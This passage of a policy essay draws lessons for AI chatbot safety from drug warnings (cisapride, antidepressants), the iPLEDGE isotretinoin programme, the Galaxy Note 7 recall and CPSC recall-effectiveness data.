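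The number of people at risk probably fell proportionally more than these shares did. The three sites had 24,840 cisapride users in the year before the warning and 22,459 in the year after, a drop of about 10%. If use dropped by the same percentage at all three, the number of users who should not have been taking the drug fell by between 13% and 17%, mostly because fewer people took cisapride. The warning may have caused some of the drop in use, but a change in the number of people these insurers covered could have too.

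Pharmacy claims from a large New England health insurer show more improvement in one part of the problem. After the June 1998 warning, same-day collection of cisapride and a forbidden drug fell by 66%. A letter to doctors in October 1995 had made no discernible difference. The 1998 letter went to more people, attracted more publicity, and came with an effort to put the warning into pharmacies' information systems. Most patients who received both drugs got them from the same pharmacy, so a pharmacist who saw an alert could stop the second one.

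These results are compatible because the New England figures cover only drug combinations, while Smalley and colleagues also counted illnesses. A pharmacy's computer can compare two prescriptions, but it usually has no record of a customer's heart disease. The warning seems to have worked best where a person or software checked for the danger when the drug was supplied.

The FDA considered stronger action well before the manufacturer withdrew cisapride. In November 1997, a task force raised withdrawal as an option, and in December the medical officer responsible for the drug argued for it. The agency kept revising the label instead. By May 1998, it had 187 reports of heart problems among users, including 38 deaths, though such reports do not prove that the drug was responsible. GAO found that the FDA had no criteria for deciding which safety action to take or when. In the final warning, described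 in *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort* (Gottlieb, 2000), the FDA told doctors to test a patient's heart before prescribing cisapride. Within two months, the manufacturer announced the withdrawal.

Warnings came within weeks of the first signal, but the remedy that kept cisapride from most patients took five and a half years. Each new version of the label gave the agency something to do and a reason to wait before doing more. An AI company could fall into the same habit by rewriting a warning banner after every incident.

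A warning label is even less likely to work when nobody can tell who is at risk. The painkiller Bextra caused rare but severe skin reactions, and FDA safety staff said in 2004 that they knew very little about what made a patient vulnerable. The agency added a boxed warning that December. In April 2005 it asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug, partly because the reactions were hard to predict. A chatbot's false answers can turn up in almost any conversation, which makes them more like Bextra's skin reactions than cisapride's heart problems.

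The cisapride warning also had an advantage over AI labels because it went to doctors, who had medical training, could look up the patient's illnesses, and controlled access to the drug. A person reading a banner above a chat window has none of this help, so the weak effects found in experiments on chatbot labels are unsurprising. But a chatbot company can check at the moment of use, as the pharmacies did. If a user has mentioned a heart condition in a logged chat, the software can take this into account before it answers a question about medicines.

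A warning on a chatbot would be harder to evaluate than the one on cisapride. Cisapride was the same drug in 1999 as in 1997, so Smalley and colleagues could compare the two years fairly. Developers may update a chatbot several times a year, and any update could reduce or increase the harm.

### The dispute over antidepressants

The cisapride warning had too little effect, but critics say the FDA's later warning on antidepressants had too much. The agency put a boxed warning on the drugs in October 2004, after trials found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among children and adolescents taking them than among those taking a placebo. In 2007, it extended the warning to adults under 25.

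The warnings were mainly meant to get doctors and families to watch young patients closely when they started an antidepressant or changed the dose. Many doctors seem to have prescribed fewer antidepressants instead. *Duty to Warn*, a 2020 commentary, cites evidence of substantial falls in prescriptions for children and adolescents. Prescriptions also fell for people the warnings did not cover, according to *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents* (2020), which studies a similar warning in Japan and reviews the evidence from elsewhere.

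Some depressed teenagers may have come to harm if they went without treatment. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* (2019) points to reports that suicidal events among severely depressed people rose as prescriptions declined. It also describes two patients whose refusal to take antidepressants may have increased their risk. These cases illustrate how a warning might do harm, but two are too few to estimate how often that happens.

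Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn* (the original paper, not the commentary of the same name), argue that the trials justified the warning and criticise research that attributes an increase in suicides to it. One study claimed that the trials showed no added risk from fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, but Spielmans and colleagues think its measure of suicidal behaviour was probably invalid. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, add that critics of the warning cited several ecological studies misleadingly.

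An ecological study compares trends in whole populations without following individuals. It might show that suicides in a country rose in the same years that antidepressant prescriptions fell. But it cannot show whether the people who died had gone without the drug, and many other things could have changed in those years. The trials avoid these problems by assigning the drug at random, but they don't test the effect of the warning.

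Both sides could be right about their own evidence. In an invented example, an antidepressant given to 10,000 young patients causes 20 suicide attempts in the first weeks and prevents 30 over the following year. If a warning leads doctors to watch new patients closely, it might prevent half of the 20 attempts while the drug still prevents the 30 later ones. But if the warning leads all 10,000 to go without the drug, it prevents the 20 attempts and allows the 30 that the drug would have prevented. The warning is accurate in both cases, but whether it reduces suicide attempts overall depends on how doctors and patients respond.

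A warning's effect also depends on what patients do instead. The *Duty to Warn* commentary reports that the use of antipsychotics and sedatives rose after the warning, while the use of psychotherapy did not change significantly. Some of the risk may therefore have moved to other drugs. The commentary also reports more suicide attempts and deaths in this period, yet it agrees with Spielmans and colleagues that doctors have a duty to warn. The fall in prescribing is better established than any effect on suicide, in either direction.

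Anyone measuring the effect of a chatbot warning on self-harm will have much less data than researchers on antidepressants. Those researchers have death certificates, hospital records and prescriptions, and they were still arguing about the result more than 15 years later. Hospitals don't routinely record whether a patient had been confiding in a chatbot.

### Who checks an isotretinoin prescription

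Isotretinoin clears severe acne, but it can cause serious birth defects if a woman takes it while pregnant. The drug works well enough that regulators have kept it on the market, and since the 1980s American manufacturers have tried increasingly strict ways of keeping it from pregnant women. A programme called SMART had only limited success, so the FDA asked for a stricter one. In 2006, the four manufacturers introduced iPLEDGE, which restricts who can get the drug and requires a monthly check.

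*What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (2006) describes how the programme worked at its launch. Everyone who handled the drug had to register in one database, including wholesalers, pharmacies, doctors and all patients, male as well as female. For a woman who could become pregnant, the process went as follows:

1. The doctor entered the results of two negative pregnancy tests and the two forms of contraception that the patient had agreed to use.
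2. The patient signed a consent form and separately told the system which two forms she was using.
3. The system compared the two entries. If they matched and the other conditions were met, it authorised the prescription.
4. The pharmacist checked for this authorisation before handing over the drug.
5. The doctor repeated the test and the counselling every month, and the patient answered the system's questions again.

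No single person could let a prescription through. If a doctor forgot the test, the pharmacy would find no authorisation. This is much stronger than a warning. It resembles the pharmacy alerts that seem to have helped with cisapride, except that the pharmacist could not ignore it.

The programme still depends on what patients say about their private lives. The database can show that two entries match, but not that anyone uses the contraception. A woman can also declare that she is abstaining from sex, which exempts her from using contraception. Nobody can verify this, just as an app cannot verify the date of birth a teenager types in.

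### Pregnancies before and after iPLEDGE

Doctors, patients and manufacturers reported more than 4,600 pregnancies among isotretinoin users between 2006 and 2017, according to *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (2025). The rate was highest in the programme's first year, at 0.65%, and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%.

The peak does not necessarily mean that iPLEDGE made things worse, because a programme that registers every patient and requires monthly tests will also discover pregnancies that nobody would have reported before. A chatbot company that improved its monitoring and launched a new filter in the same month would have the same difficulty interpreting a rise in reported harm.

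Other countries offer a rough comparison. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* (2024), a German study, compiles the following rates of pregnancies exposed to the drug.

| Country | Exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users | Why the figure is a range |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997–2017 | 3.3 to 6.5 | The rate varied over the period |
| Germany | 3.5 to 6.7 | Narrower and wider ways of counting |
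| Canada (four provinces), 1996–2011 | 3.1 to 6.2 | Narrower and wider ways of counting |
| France, 1987–2011 | 0.32 to 0.95 | Results from several studies |

Canada's voluntary programme called for written consent, two pregnancy tests before treatment and two forms of contraception, but had no database to enforce this. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* reports that among 59,271 Canadian patients, only 24% to 33% used oral contraceptives during treatment. Yet Canada's rate of exposed pregnancies was about the same as the American rate.

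This comparison is weak evidence against iPLEDGE. The American figures come from reports to the FDA and the Canadian ones from health records, which may capture a different share of pregnancies. The American period also includes nine years before iPLEDGE began. The French rate is a tenth of the German one, which may reflect how those studies counted, since it is hard to see another explanation.

A comparison within one health system should be more reliable. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a study of women treated by Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, under SMART and then under iPLEDGE. The study covered 9,912 courses of treatment and 29 exposed pregnancies. The review reports that the risk fell significantly under iPLEDGE, but the 2025 paper on the European programme states that iPLEDGE brought no significant reduction compared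 with SMART.

The Kaiser data included only 29 pregnancies, too few to detect anything but a large change. If each programme had covered half of the courses, a statistically significant difference would have required a split of about 21 to 8, a fall of around 60%. The national figures show no sign of a fall that large. iPLEDGE most likely improved on SMART slightly or not at all. Both programmes may still have prevented many pregnancies, but there is no group of users without a programme to compare them with.

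The programme does seem to have reduced isotretinoin use. The same review of isotretinoin in pregnancy cites an analysis of insurance claims from 2004 to 2008 that found prescriptions declined after iPLEDGE began. The share of women also prescribed contraceptives rose slightly, but only temporarily. Fewer prescriptions mean fewer exposed pregnancies, but they also mean that some people with severe acne went without a drug that works. The claims don't show how many.

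An AI company could run the mechanical part of such a programme more cheaply than drug makers can, because it already controls access. It could let a customer's permission to use a risky function expire every month and renew it only when the customer confirms certain facts. Anthropic's list of approved organisations for Mythos 5 was a simple version of this, without the monthly renewal. For ordinary consumers, the company would have no equivalent of the doctors and pharmacists who make iPLEDGE work, who have licences to lose and don't work for the manufacturer. They can also rely on a pregnancy test for a clear answer, but no test shows that a person is about to misuse a chatbot or grow dependent on it.

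### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung launched the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016, and some of the batteries soon caught fire. Samsung could not repair the batteries remotely, but it used software updates first to limit how far they would charge and later to stop the phones from working, so that owners would return them.

| Date | Step in the United States | Share of recalled phones returned |
|---|---|---|
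| 15 September 2016 | First recall, of about 1 million phones | |
| 27 September | | More than 60%, including South Korea |
| 13 October | Second recall, of all 1.9 million phones | |
| 4 November | Samsung announces a 60% limit on charging and repeated reminders | Nearly 85% |
| 9 December | Samsung announces an update that stops the phones from charging or connecting | More than 93% |
| 24 January 2017 | | 97% |

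The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees the safety of most household goods, announced both recalls with Samsung. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016) told owners to switch off their phones at once and offered them a refund, a different phone, or a new Note 7 with a different battery.

Some replacement Note 7s also caught fire. Less than a month after the first recall, Samsung had to recall the replacements and stopped making the phone. In *Statement from US CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, Kaye expressed concern that people who had exchanged their phones were "now at risk again".

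Fortune (2016) reported in late September that Samsung had recovered more than 60% of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States. This was an excellent rate, especially as the American recall was less than two weeks old, but some owners had received replacements that were also dangerous. Samsung had chosen a remedy before it understood the fault. It published its findings only in January 2017, after 700 engineers had tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries (Samsung's *Our safety promise*). In September it could have offered only refunds and other models. It would have lost more customers that way, but the remedy would not have depended on a correct diagnosis.

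The published incident counts are little help in judging the remedies. The first Galaxy Note7 recall notice lists 92 reports of overheating and 26 of burns. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) lists 96 reports, 23 of them new, and only 13 of burns. These totals don't add up unless Samsung had dropped some of the earlier reports, and the second notice gives no explanation.

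### Capping and then disabling the phones

Samsung moved to limit charging on the Note7 abroad before it did so in the United States. In mid-September, the company planned an update for South Korea that would stop the battery from charging beyond 60%, according to Weiss (2016), in *Samsung to Limit Note7 Battery Charges to 60% as Recall Continues*. It began a compulsory update with the same limit in Europe on 31 October (Android Authority's *Samsung issuing update to European Note 7s limiting battery to 60%* (2016)). American owners got their update in November, along with a reminder that appeared whenever they charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen.

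The limit throttled the phone for two purposes. A battery with less charge may be less likely to overheat, and a phone that runs out by the afternoon is less pleasant to keep. TechRadar's *Still using your Galaxy Note 7?* noted that Samsung had not said whether a 60% charge was safer. Samsung does not appear to have published the rate of fires among capped phones either, so the limit's direct effect on safety is unknown.

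Owners had trouble avoiding the update. One TechRadar reader postponed it, but the phone eventually installed it and then had no service for about 45 minutes.

In December, Samsung announced a much stronger measure, an update that would stop the phones from charging or working as mobile devices. The company planned to start distributing it on 19 December and finish within 30 days. Verizon, the largest American mobile network, at first refused to send it because owners without another phone might not be able to call for help in an emergency (Fortune (2016)). It changed its mind on 15 December (Pressman (2016), *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*).

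Verizon's objection was reasonable, since switching off a product can harm people who depend on it. But by then owners had been able to get a refund for three months, and Samsung was offering extra money to those who exchanged their phones. The case for leaving a dangerous product in use weakens as owners get more notice and better alternatives. Character.AI and OpenAI faced the same problem when they took a chatbot away from people who relied on it, but they could not offer each user an equivalent replacement.

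The return rates suggest, but do not prove, that the updates helped. Of the 1.9 million phones recalled in the United States, about 285,000 (15%) had not been returned when Samsung announced the limit. Five weeks later, on 9 December, when Samsung announced the disabling update, that number had fallen by a little over half, to about 133,000. By late January, six and a half weeks after that, it had fallen by a little over half again, to about 57,000.

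Some owners would have returned their phones anyway, and airlines had banned the Note 7 from flights. There was also no comparison group of owners without the updates. However, the owners who were easiest to persuade had already returned their phones in September and October, so one would expect returns to slow without new pressure, but the pace barely dropped.

Once the disabling update existed, the return rate became a less useful measure, because a Note 7 that can no longer charge should be fairly safe even if its owner keeps it. The number of remaining phones that had installed the update was more important, but Samsung's statements don't include it.

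AI companies need few of these measures for a model on their own servers, because they can withdraw it without having to collect anything from customers. Samsung's method is more relevant to AI that runs on the customer's own device, such as Apple's news summaries. The maker can push an update even to reluctant owners, as long as their devices still connect to its servers. A company that wants people to leave an old, flawed model could also follow Samsung's gradual approach by capping use of the model, reminding users that a replacement is available, and switching the old one off only when most have moved.

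### How few people answer an ordinary recall

Kaye (2017), in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, contrasted Samsung's 97% with the "frustratingly and dangerously low" response to many other recalls. At a July 2017 workshop, CPSC staff presented figures for 865 cases that the agency had closed between fiscal years 2013 and 2016. In these cases, companies had refunded, replaced or repaired about 65% of all affected products and about 6% of those that had already reached consumers (CPSC, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts*, 2018).

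The large gap arises because many recalled products are still in warehouses and shops. Suppose a company recalls 10,000 toasters, of which 7,000 are unsold. It corrects 6,300 of the unsold toasters (90%) and 180 of the sold ones (6%). The company can report a correction rate of 65%, although 2,820 of the 3,000 toasters in people's kitchens are as dangerous as before. These figures are invented, but the two key percentages are close to the agency's own.

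Several factors affect how many consumers respond:

| Type of recall or product | Share of consumers' products corrected |
|---|---|
| Company announces the recall in a press release | About 6% |
| Company can contact all or nearly all buyers directly | About 50% |
| Products under $20 | About 4% |
| Products of $10,000 or more | About 32% |

Direct contact seems to matter most, though the kind of product may explain part of the difference. Two of the recalls with very high response rates were for emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help. The makers knew who had them, and the owners had an obvious reason to want one that worked.

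Samsung had several advantages in this respect. The Note 7 cost at least $850, mobile networks could contact owners through the phone itself, and the fires were in the news for weeks. Car makers can do as well by sending software over the air, which doesn't require owners to return anything. Tesla, for example, has a completion rate of nearly 99%.

CPSC staff found lower correction rates in the cases where they had judged the hazard more serious. In three of the 865 cases, someone died after the company announced the recall.

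A recall can work even when its correction rate is low. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) gives the example of a parent who hears about a recall of a toy from a fast food meal and may throw the toy away, which removes the danger but doesn't count as a correction. The rate can also be too high, because when a company sends out repair kits, CPSC knows how many people asked for one but not how many installed it. Kids In Danger's *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017) notes that recalls with poor response rates tend to stay open longer, so the agency's figures for closed cases leave many of them out.

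Some people also claim refunds dishonestly. The CPSC warned in its *Request for Information Regarding Consumer Product Recall Fraud* (2026) that this may "distort recall performance data". For example, a person who claims a refund for a toaster they never owned raises the correction rate without making anyone safer.

AI companies could do much better than toaster makers on most of these points. They can contact every user who has an account, and they can tell from their logs whether people have stopped using a faulty function.

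These logs help regulators only if companies hand over the figures. Firms that recall a product normally have to send CPSC a monthly progress report. GAO examined recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020 and found that only 61% of firms had submitted more than three-quarters of their reports, while a quarter of firms had submitted fewer than half. In one case, CPSC heard nothing about a recall for ten months. The agency did not track missing reports across all its recalls, so it could not tell how widespread the problem was.
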